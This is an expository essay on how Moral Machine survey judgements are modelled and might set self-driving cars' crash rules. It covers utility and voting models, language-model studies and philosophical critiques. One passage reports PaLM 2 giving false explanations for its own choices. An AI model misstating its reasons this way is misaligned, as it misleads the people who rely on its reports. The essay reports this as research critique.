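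Knowing the reasons behind a preference helps a designer extend it to new cases. A Moral Machine respondent who spares a child over an adult may think that children are vulnerable, or that everyone deserves the chance to live a reasonable number of years. Gros and colleagues list these as separate considerations. Both lead to the same answer here, but they conflict when the choice is between an adult of forty and a frail pedestrian of ninety. Someone concerned about vulnerability would favour the older person, while someone concerned about years of life would favour the younger.

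## How well a short list of principles predicts the judgements

Designers who want to base a car's rule on people's answers to the Moral Machine need to know whether a short rule can reproduce those answers. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 15,226,477 judgements about dilemmas in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and scored it on the rest, so no model could score well by memorising answers. The score measured only how well a model predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were right.

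### A model with 22 numbers

The 22 numbers are the 20 character values and two penalties mentioned earlier. They give each side of the road a value:

$$v=\sum_i u_i l_i+\lambda_{\text{swerve}}f_{\text{swerve}}+\lambda_{\text{illegal}}f_{\text{illegal}}.$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side, and $u_i$ is the value of one such character, called its utility. The term $f_{\text{swerve}}$ is 1 if the car has to swerve to save that side, and $f_{\text{illegal}}$ is 1 if the people on it are crossing illegally. Otherwise they are 0. Both $\lambda$s are negative, so they act as penalties. The probability that a respondent saves the left side is then

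$$P(\text{left})=\frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}}+e^{v_{\text{right}}}}.$$

If the two sides have equal values, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that 73% of people will save a side that is ahead by 1, and that 88% will save a side that is ahead by 2.

Agrawal and colleagues call this the hybrid model because it combines a utilitarian part, the sum of utilities, with two principles that don't depend on who dies. They compared it with a neural network that received the same information but had over 3,000 adjustable numbers. The network could, for example, assign a different value to a girl depending on who was with her.

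### Learning from the network's predictions

The network predicted people's choices slightly better than the hybrid model, so the hybrid model was missing something. To find what a model is missing, researchers usually look at the cases where its prediction is furthest from the data. In a large survey, many of those gaps are noise. If 100 people judge a dilemma on which opinion is evenly split, the percentage choosing each option has a standard deviation of five points from chance alone. Among a thousand such dilemmas, the worst will probably be off by about 15 points.

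Let $f$ be the true share of people who would choose one side, $y$ the share in the data and $g$ the model's prediction. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then on average

$$(y-g)^2=(f-g)^2+\sigma^2.$$

Only the first term on the right reflects a fault in the model. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the model with the network's prediction instead of with $y$. This shows the model's faults more clearly once the network's own errors are small compared with the noise. They assumed this was so once the network began to outperform the simple model. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a preliminary version of the work, found that the network needed about 100,000 judgements to do so. Agrawal and colleagues call the method "scientific regret minimization" because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided.

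The hybrid model's prediction was furthest from the data in a dilemma where 99.4% of respondents chose to run over four people to spare four animals. The model had predicted that 11.5% would, and the network's prediction was close to that, at 16.8%, which gave little reason to change the model. In another dilemma, none of the 1,124 respondents chose to kill the group on the left, though the network predicted that 44% would. A researcher who treated such results as moral preferences would have added principles to explain them.

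Sometimes the data correctly showed that the hybrid model was wrong but overstated its error. When an old woman and a pregnant woman were crossing illegally and the alternative was to hit a dog and a cat, only 5.1% of 924 respondents chose to kill the women. The hybrid model had predicted 59.1% and the network 25.8%. In twelve similar dilemmas the share was between 14.7% and 35.8%, which suggests that the network's prediction was closer to the true share than the observed 5.1% was.

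### When two penalties outweighed a person

The hybrid model's predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas between a human and an animal. In one, the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. Of the 2,541 people who judged it, 30.1% chose to kill the person. The hybrid model predicted 69.9%, and the network predicted 27.2%. The preliminary version gives a similar example with a man and a cat, in which 69.2% of respondents saved the man and the model predicted that 30.8% would.

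The error comes from adding the penalties. Let $h$ be how much more the model values the person than the animal, $s$ the size of the penalty for swerving and $c$ the size of the penalty for crossing illegally. To save the person, the car must swerve for someone who is breaking the law, so the model favours the person only if

$$h>s+c.$$

A prediction of 69.9% means that $s+c$ exceeded $h$ by about 0.84. Each penalty may be reasonable by itself, and both were estimated mostly from dilemmas between people. This error is less likely with larger groups, because $h$ counts once for each person and each penalty only once for the whole side. With three people against three similar animals, the comparison is between $3h$ and $s+c$.

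Agrawal and colleagues repaired the model by adding a principle that favours the humans whenever a dilemma is between humans and animals. To match the answers in the example, the principle would have to add about 1.7 to the person's side, so that it leads by 0.84 instead of trailing by 0.84. The researchers found a similar problem in dilemmas between old and young. Both contrasts are among the six in the survey, so they added a principle for each of the six.

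The new principle then failed for criminals, whom respondents were much less willing to save instead of an animal. The model needed an exception for them, and some philosophers believe that such exceptions never end. In later rounds, Agrawal and colleagues added contrasts for groups such as doctors and pregnant women and divided age more finely. They also let the weight of each contrast depend on whether the car had to swerve and who was crossing legally.

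| Model | Numbers to fit | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 2 | 63.0% |
| Utilities only | 20 | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 28 | 76.0% |
| Final model, with three-way interactions | 211 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% |
| Upper bound: the majority answer to each dilemma | one per dilemma | 80.4% |

### How many interactions matter

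The final model has more weights than it needs, because three of the nine weights in each of its 21 contrasts can be calculated from the other six. That leaves at most 148 independent numbers, far fewer than the millions of dilemmas they cover. Most of the accuracy comes from the first few numbers. With 28, the model's accuracy is within 0.8 percentage points of the network's. In the preliminary version the gap was smaller, at 77.1% against 77.4%.

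Interactions therefore make little difference to average accuracy, but finding the right ones takes thought. Agrawal and colleagues also tried an automatic search, starting from the hybrid model's features and all their two-way and three-way combinations, more than 1,500 features. The search ended with 181 features and 75.8% accuracy, slightly below that of the 28-feature model. It failed because "one side is human and the other is animal" depends on all 20 character types at once, so no combination of three can express it. A person who notices that the dilemma is about species can add it as a single yes/no feature.

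In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automate this way of finding features, which they call the "method of staring". A language model reads the cases that a simple formula gets wrong and rewrites the formula. They tested the automated method on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. After five rounds, the best formula predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, a large neural model of human behaviour.

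*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) first described people in the same experiment as picking the product with more expert approvals and using the most reliable expert only to break ties. But people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority, and a weighted average of the two considerations predicted their choices better. If moral judgements work the same way, a strict priority order will summarise them poorly even when it lists the right considerations.

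### How much of the error is disagreement

The final model predicts 23.2% of choices incorrectly. People answer the same dilemma differently, so no rule that makes the same prediction for everyone could predict every choice. A lookup table that predicts the majority answer for each dilemma sets the upper bound on such a rule's accuracy, and it is wrong 19.6% of the time. Disagreement among respondents therefore accounts for at least about 84% of the final model's errors.

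The true limit is probably below 80.4%, because Agrawal and colleagues scored the lookup table on the same judgements they had used to fill it in. If only one person judged a dilemma, the table is always right about it. If three people each answered by tossing a coin, the table would still be right 75% of the time on average, because the majority always includes at least two of them. The models had to predict answers to dilemmas they hadn't seen.

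More recent work has reached about the same accuracy. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on several million Moral Machine judgements. It had about 104,000 adjustable numbers and predicted 77.1% of choices in new scenarios, while a larger version predicted 77.5%. They used a different part of the data, so a difference of less than a point from the earlier models means little, but a much larger network did not improve accuracy much.

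Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used eight of a person's Moral Machine judgements to predict five others. A model that gave each person their own weights, while also learning from the rest of the group, predicted better than one with the same weights for everyone. Some of the second model's error therefore comes from lasting disagreement between people, which a car with one rule for everybody cannot accommodate.

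People also judge the same case differently at different times. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that when participants judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, between 8% and 20% moved to the opposite side of the scale, depending on the dilemma. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time in controversial cases and at most 1% of the time in easy ones. Even a model that always predicted each participant's usual answer would be wrong that often.

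### Three follow-up experiments

A long search through a large dataset can turn up patterns that are due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore recruited 2,086 people online to test three of their findings, and registered their predictions in advance.

In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a man who was a criminal, homeless, old or none of these. Across six versions that varied the signal and the car's direction, 63% to 78% saved the criminal, which was 9 to 24 percentage points fewer than saved any of the other men. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Among the website's users, only 37% to 56% had saved the criminal, and in three of the six versions most had saved the dog. A rule fitted to the website's data could therefore have a car kill a criminal to spare a dog in situations where most of the new participants saved the criminal.

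The second experiment tested whether people are more lenient towards children who cross illegally without an adult. In the Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, 64% saved him rather than an old man, but only 52% did so when the same adult was added to both sides. When the boy was crossing legally, 88% saved him with or without the added adults. The hybrid model predicts no change in either case, because the added adult's utility cancels out.

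Agrawal and colleagues predicted four differences of this kind in the new experiment and found three. They expected no difference in eight other comparisons and found none in seven of them. However, the percentages in their supplement run in the opposite direction: more people saved the children who had an adult with them. Swapped column headings would explain this, but this should be checked before a designer relies on the result.

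The third experiment tested what people assume when there is no pedestrian signal. Participants chose between saving a man and a woman, or between saving an athlete and a large person. When the car was heading for the woman or the athlete, the share of participants who saved them was about halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the man or the large person, the share was far below halfway. For example, 14% saved a man in the car's path, while the halfway point was 25%. All eight predictions in this experiment were correct.

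Agrawal and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt to those they already want to save. A car programmed to copy this pattern would treat a missing signal as a reason not to save a man, but not as a reason not to save a woman. This rule would predict people's judgements accurately, but German law would forbid it.

### Good averages and bad cases

Correcting the error about humans and animals only slightly improved the model's overall accuracy. Pairing each of the 18 human types with a dog or a cat gives 36 combinations. If each combination drew 2,541 judgements with the person crossing illegally in the car's path, together they would make up 0.6% of the data. Preferring the animal in all of them would lower accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy might never notice that the model favoured a cat over a man.

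The final model predicts as well as the network on average, but it is badly wrong about some dilemmas. In one, it predicted that 56.0% of people would choose to kill the group on the left, while the network predicted 28.3% and 26.9% of the 175 respondents did. The published lists of the largest errors include only dilemmas with more than 100 answers, and most dilemmas had far fewer. A safer test would score the rule separately on each kind of case a designer can think of, such as one person against one animal.

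The model's success also depends on the survey's limited range. The six contrasts that improved the hybrid model were the ones the survey's designers had used to generate most of the dilemmas, so the principles partly describe how the dilemmas were generated. A real accident might put a man with a dog on one side and a woman on the other, which is not a choice between humans and animals. It could also involve injuries and probabilities, for which the model has no weights.

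A formula can match people's choices without following their reasoning. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports how 20 people said they would decide who should receive a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or gave a feature uneven weight across its range, and some ignored certain features to make the decision easier. Suppose someone thinks a patient's age matters only above 70. A formula that lowers a patient's priority slightly with each year of age might predict most of that person's choices, but it would wrongly favour a 25-year-old over a 45-year-old.

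## Deciding new cases from past judgements

A formula that predicts how people would judge a dilemma could also determine what the car does. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also ran the Moral Machine, proposed this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argue that there is no agreed set of correct principles to program, so a car in an unavoidable accident should do what the public would vote for. There is no time to hold a vote before a crash, so their software learns beforehand to predict how each person would vote.

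### From 18 million comparisons to one set of weights

The starting data were 18,254,285 Moral Machine judgements by 1,303,778 people. Each judgement compares two outcomes, and 23 numbers describe each outcome: the number of characters of each of 20 types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

The software then fits 23 weights to each voter. If the list $x$ describes an outcome and the list $\beta$ holds a voter's weights, the outcome's score is the weighted sum $\beta\cdot x$, as in the hybrid model. People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds some random variation to each score. The probability that the voter prefers $x$ to another outcome $z$ is

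$$P(x\text{ over }z)=\Phi(\beta\cdot x-\beta\cdot z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84%, and a lead of 3 gives 99.9%. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

The third step averages the weights of all $N$ voters. In an accident, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest:

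$$\bar\beta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i,\qquad\text{choose the }x\text{ with the highest }\bar\beta\cdot x.$$

Suppose a car can save either two adults crossing on red or one child crossing on green. In this example, three features describe the people saved, and crossing on red counts once for the whole group.

| | Weight: adult | Weight: child | Weight: crossing on red | Score: save adults | Score: save child |
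|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.25 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The first voter would save the adults and the second would save the child. The average weights favour the child, because the second voter's scores are further apart. If we add a third voter with the same weights as the first, the average weights still favour the child, by 2 to 1.67, although two of the three would save the adults.

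Averaging therefore gives more influence to voters with strong preferences, as measured by the gap between their scores. But a large gap only means that a voter would almost never answer the other way. A voter who answers consistently may care no more than one who finds the choice painful and wavers.

### Why the voting rule drops out

Voting rules can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose 40% of voters rank three manoeuvres A, B, C, another 35% rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25% rank them B, C, A. A wins if only first places count. But if a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins, and B would also beat either of the others in a two-way vote. It would be a problem if an engineer's choice between these rules determined who was harmed in an accident.

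Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in their system. Their theorem covers every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because voters moved it up their rankings. Most familiar rules qualify, including counting first places and awarding points. In the averaged model, the option with the highest score always wins or ties under any such rule, because the random variation is the same for every option. If A has a higher score than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped, so B cannot win under such a rule unless A also wins.

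Choosing the manoeuvre with the highest score also has a practical advantage. If the planner drops a losing manoeuvre from its list, the winner stays the same, whereas it can change under a points system with ordinary rankings.

However, the theorem applies to the averaged model, and it is true because of the averaging. No single set of average weights can produce the divided electorate in the example above. The rules agree because the third step removes the factions they would have disagreed about.

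### What 98.2% agreement measures

To find out how much the averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared it with a fuller vote. They drew voters at random, drew a ranking from each voter's model, and added up the points. Across 3,000 test cases for each number of options, the averaged weights picked the same winner as the fuller vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The methods disagree on the three voters above. In the fuller vote, the two milder voters would each save the adults 84% of the time and the third almost never would, so the adults win with 56% of the vote.

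These percentages measure only how well the averaging works. If every weight of every voter changed sign, so that everybody wanted to kill the larger group and spare the cat, the agreement in cases with two options would still be 98.2%.

The percentages are also not evidence that each voter's model matches the voter. Noothigattu and colleagues could check this match only with simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted weights led to the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time. With twenty features, the figure was 74.6%. The models of real voters used 23 features and only about 14 answers per voter.

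Fourteen answers are too few to determine 23 weights. Many different sets of weights will usually fit all of a voter's answers perfectly, and doubling every weight in such a set makes the answers look more probable. Fitting the weights therefore requires a constraint, such as a penalty on large weights, to stop them growing. This constraint also affects how much each voter counts in the average.

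Kim and colleagues dealt with the shortage by letting voters borrow from each other. In their model, each person's weights $w_i$ come from a distribution shared by the group:

$$w_i\sim\text{Normal}(w^{\text{group}},\Sigma).$$

If a person has judged few dilemmas involving a feature, the model gives that feature a weight close to the group's average, then lets the weight move away from the average as the person answers more. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how weights tend to vary together across people. If people who value babies highly also value pregnant women highly, the model can raise the weight on pregnant women for someone who has favoured babies but has only judged dilemmas with babies. The model also splits characters into shared traits, so it can use a judgement about a female doctor to estimate the weights for both women and doctors.

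The model's predictions improved as the number of respondents increased from 4 to 128, while those of a model that treated every person separately did not. American respondents took longer over dilemmas that the model rated as close to even, which suggests that people found those dilemmas hard.

The model fills the gaps in an unusual person's views with everyone else's. This is a problem if the purpose is a vote, because a small minority that answers few questions will look more like the majority than it is.

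### Complete coverage of 23 features

The voting system always gives an answer, even when there are ten options and its voters saw only two at a time. But it can distinguish accidents only by the features it encodes. None of these records whether the car stays on course or swerves, so the system scores killing a man by staying in lane the same as killing him by turning into his lane. Moral Machine respondents showed only a weak preference for staying on course, so omitting this feature may reduce predictive accuracy only slightly. But for anyone who thinks that killing and letting die differ morally, the system omits the main question.

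The system also cannot use the 40% chance that hitting the island kills the passenger. A designer could multiply the passenger's weight by 0.4, but the voters were never asked about that adjustment. The system scores a bus with forty passengers by extrapolating from groups of at most five. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their features leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, and they question whether gender and profession should be included.

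### Asking a language model

Researchers can describe an accident to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in ordinary words instead of a list of features, and ask it to choose. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave up to 50,000 such descriptions to four models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Most of them usually answered, and they mostly favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. PaLM 2, however, slightly favoured saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked it to explain choices that saved the smaller group, it often replied, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." That explanation was false, so a designer can't assume that a model's stated reason accounts for its choice.

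bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. They calculated the same nine effects as the original survey, where an effect of 0.6 means that the favoured side survives 80% of the time. GPT-4 mostly leaned the same way as people, but further.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
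| More characters over fewer | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over large people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

When preferences conflict, a model that exaggerates some more than others may decide differently from most people. GPT-4's preference for pedestrians over passengers is five times as strong as people's, while its preference for larger groups is about one and a half times as strong. It might therefore sacrifice two passengers for one pedestrian where most people would not. Exaggeration alone might not matter, since a car that always follows the majority also turns an 80% preference into a 100% policy.

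Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with an effect of 0.7, but a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. If a car relied on such a model, a routine software update could change whom it protects without anyone deciding that it should.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations, about 95% of them released in 2024 or 2025, and measured how far each model's judgements were from people's across all nine effects combined. The distance shrank slowly with model size, in proportion to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger reduced the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and this effect was strongest in small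 models.

Closeness to the survey is probably not the right target. The German ban on personal characteristics seems to require a model to ignore age, sex, fitness and status. If a model did so and matched people exactly on the other five preferences, its distance from people would be $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.1^2+0.2^2+0.3^2}\approx0.62$, using the rounded human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give. The closest of their 52 models was at 0.6. By this measure, a model that obeyed the ban perfectly would look no better than a version of GPT-4 that favoured women over men more strongly than people do.

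### Answers that depend on the wording

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 dilemmas, machine-translated them into 107 languages and gave them to 19 language models, presenting the two options in both orders. Few models came close to human preferences, and their answers varied with the language. The closest, Llama 3.1 70B, always chose humans over animals in most languages but gave animals more weight in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. Models matched human preferences no better in widely spoken languages than in others.

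A car's software would have to turn sensor data into a description, and the wording of that description can affect a model's answer even when the language stays the same. Jin and colleagues rewrote prompts in five ways for two models and 14 languages. In about three quarters of cases, at least four of the five versions got the same answer. In the rest, the choice of victim depended heavily on phrasing.

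Different tests can also give different results for the same family of models. In Jin and colleagues' study, Llama 3 models were among those whose choices were closest to people's, while *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), which used ten languages and 6,500 scenarios, found that Llama 3 preferred saving fewer people. The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of Llama 3. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), telling GPT-4o to answer as a progressive person reversed its preference for people of high status.

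More recent models have similar problems, at least when they answer without reasoning first. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers of GPT-5.2 and four other models fitted any ranking. The models read short stories unrelated to cars, and each question asked which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of cruelty. If a model rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking fits its answers.

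Each model answered 12 sets of questions, 60 sets in total. In 36 sets, the answers fitted a single ranking, in that the model favoured the higher-ranked option in every pair, however slightly. Only 8 sets passed when Wasson and colleagues required at least 90% confidence on each pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or where the answers stopped fitting one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

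Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, broadly similar to the one most people give, but the pooled rankings matched none of the individual sets. A regulator who saw only the average would think that the model had stable priorities, but the car would get a single answer to a single description, not an average.

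### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that takes over from the ordinary driving software only when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right, based on 40 numbers about the scene, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each path.

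The decision network learned from human feedback, as chatbots do. Two people who had never studied ethical theory compared pairs of simulated manoeuvres and picked the one they thought more ethical. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Its scores made up 70% of the decision network's reward, and fixed safety rules made up the rest. Of the 200 scenarios, 40 were held back for testing.

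Mbrice and colleagues made two versions, a utilitarian one meant to hit as few pedestrians as possible and a Kantian one meant to stay on course in every scenario. The Kantian version learned to do so, but a program that ignored the scene would score 100%, and Mbrice and colleagues treat the result only as a check that the training worked. The rule is also a doubtful reading of Kant's ban on using people merely as a means, since a car that swerves into someone is not using them to save the people ahead.

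With human feedback, the utilitarian version chose correctly in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the feedback and rewarded the network directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties, and that the network faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

The results don't support this. The network trained on feedback swerved right but never left, although swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. It is hard to think of a moral view that permits swerving in only one direction. The labels also count only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare them should normally have scored as correct. Mbrice and colleagues themselves report that the reward model had fitted noise in the raters' choices, which is a more ordinary explanation. The 90.3% may not be comparable,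 since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that figure.

They warn that two raters cannot represent people in general, but the experiment shows that a car trained on feedback can end up with a policy that nobody chose.

### Can a majority settle what is right?

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that a car's choices would not be right just because it had learned perfectly to do what most people wanted. They accuse many designers of the naturalistic fallacy, drawing a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. Dishonesty isn't ethical just because few people are honest. Similarly, the fact that most people would spare the executive doesn't show that a car should.

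One objection to the Moral Machine uses the example of an imagined culture that places less value on an ethnic minority. A car that learned from that culture's judgements would learn the prejudice. The Moral Machine's dilemmas never mention ethnicity, but leaving it out is itself an ethical decision, which the designers made without consulting the voters. Once they have decided which prejudices to exclude, they should justify keeping the others.

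The fitted weights measure only what people prefer, whatever their reasons, so calling them "utilities" does not help either. A utilitarian wants to maximise something good in itself, such as happiness.

The fallacy is easy to avoid by adding a premise about what ought to be. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider the premise that machines should reflect observed human values, and they reject it because people often behave badly. It is harder to reject the narrower premise that a fair vote is an acceptable way to choose when reasonable people disagree, somebody must decide, and no option violates anyone's rights. Democracies make most of their laws on roughly that basis. A fair vote does not make the outcome morally correct, but it gives people who disagree a reason to accept it. Noothigattu and colleagues say only that their system makes "credible" decisions, which fits this modest defence.

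The Moral Machine does not meet all the conditions of the narrower premise. Its users were volunteers, mostly young men. They were answering a survey and did not know that anyone might count their responses as votes, because the idea of using the answers to automate decisions came later. Some of the options they chose between probably violate rights, since a rule that gives homeless people less protection than executives treats homeless people as inferior.

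### Minorities under averaging

A fair vote should also give minorities some influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging treats them. They imagined a majority and a minority, each unanimous, and represented each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length. The angle $\theta$ between the arrows measures how much they disagree. If the minority is a share $\alpha$ of the population, the average arrow lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, where

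$$\tan\varphi=\frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}.$$

If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority gets its way in a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

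So the minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the two groups disagree most. This is a defect, but if the groups voted on each case, the minority would win none. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would also leave the minority with none, as Feffer and colleagues point out.

Their model also gives every voter an arrow of the same length, whereas the lengths can vary in Noothigattu and colleagues' system. A minority that answers very consistently could therefore win more often than these figures suggest, as the second voter did in the example with the child.

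The minority does even worse if people answer tactically. The majority can exaggerate how far its weights differ from the minority's, so that the average exactly matches the majority's real weights. Whenever the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a quiz website had no reason to answer tactically, but pedestrians' groups and car makers would if the next survey set the weights for real cars.

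Feffer and colleagues discuss picking a person at random and using that person's weights, which gives minorities their full share of influence. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of prevailing, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But economists have long found the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance. For example, the car would spare a dog over a criminal if the person drawn happened to prefer that.

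### A vote as the last resort

The best argument for the voting system is that something has to decide the cases that other rules leave open. Noothigattu and colleagues intend it only for accidents that the car has no technical means of avoiding and that legal rules do not settle. Designers could add ethical principles over time, and these would not need to answer every case because the vote would decide the rest. This structure is sensible because it covers every case and lets a principle such as the German ban on considering personal characteristics override public opinion.

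Instead of a vote, the fallback could be to stay in lane and brake, to choose at random, or to minimise expected harm. Each of these rules always gives an answer and needs no survey. To justify using a vote, one has to show that it is better than these rules, not just that some fallback is necessary. The advantage of public judgement is that without it, engineers usually choose the weights in private, for a company that wants to please its customers.

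If public judgement is used this way, a smaller and better-informed group may be more suitable than a million casual participants. Some of the same researchers helped build a similar system for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted, many of them answering as many as 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A panel for self-driving cars could include pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, who could discuss the questions before answering.

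A legal ban on using personal characteristics would also leave much less to decide. The remaining weights would mainly concern how many people are at risk, whether they are inside the car and whether they are crossing legally. A parliament could debate each of these separately, and voters could remove members who they thought had decided badly.

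## Exceptions and whether ethics can be written as rules

Most rules a designer might give a car need exceptions. A rule that gives less protection to people who cross on red needs one for small children, and a ban on endangering uninvolved people needs one for cases where the danger is only a broken wrist. A designer can add both exceptions, but some philosophers believe there will always be more. If they are right, a finite specification can give an answer in every accident, but some of those answers will be unacceptable.

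### Words with unclear edges

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but what about bicycles, roller skates or toy cars? Hart thought that a general rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of unclear ones. In his 1961 book *The Concept of Law* he called this open texture, and he traced it to the limits of the people who write rules. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles to keep the park quiet probably never asked whether quiet matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car. The argument runs:

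1. People who write a general rule choose its words with familiar cases in mind.
2. Unfamiliar cases keep arising, and some bring the writers' aims into conflict in ways they never settled.
3. In those cases, neither the words nor the aims fix the answer.
4. So no finite set of general rules fixes every answer in advance.

Suppose the car at the crossing has the rule "do not hit anyone who is crossing legally". The rule clearly protects the pedestrian on green, but it is less clear whether it protects a teenager riding an electric scooter over the crossing, or a worker kneeling there to repair the signal. A court can wait for such a case and then decide. Software cannot leave the question open, because its classifier will treat the scooter rider as either protected or unprotected. The car therefore always has an answer, but where the rule has open texture, nobody deliberately chose that answer,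 and it may depend on how somebody labelled the training images.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even core cases can be doubtful. He imagined people who want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that the truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller doubted that the rule should keep it out. The red light in the right-hand lane raises the same problem. If the pedestrian on that side has already finished crossing, the light still plainly applies to the car, but running it would save the person ahead and endanger nobody.

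According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), Hart answered critics who made too much of unclear cases by pointing out that a law can be unclear in some applications without being unclear in most. This is a fair defence of law because judges can decide the unclear cases, but a car has to deal with them by itself.

### Judgement without a code

Better wording would not help if the difficulty lies in morality itself. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, follows Aristotle in thinking that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. A kind person usually avoids hurting people's feelings, but sometimes sees that what matters is somebody else's right. McDowell thinks that people perceive which concern matters most in the case in front of them, and that nobody can lay down a general ranking of concerns beforehand. His argument is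 roughly this:

1. Whatever code a thoughtful person writes to express her moral views, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong.
2. She need not have changed her mind, so the code never captured her views.
3. People can judge consistently without following a rule that anyone could state, so consistency is no reason to expect a better code.
4. So no code captures her views.

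McDowell supports the third premise with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and believes he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his understanding as well as ours. McDowell concludes that people agree on how to follow a rule because they share a sense of what is similar to what, not because they have a formula in their heads, and that they can rely on this sense in moral cases too.

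A designer who ranks people outside the car above the passenger will have the car hit the island, even though that may kill the passenger. Suppose the pedestrian would get only a bruise. The designer adds a rule about severity. Now suppose the pedestrian is the person who cut the brake lines. The designer may feel that the ranking has gone wrong again, and McDowell would expect such cases to keep coming. (The car could not detect the last one, so an exception for it would fail on applicability anyway.)

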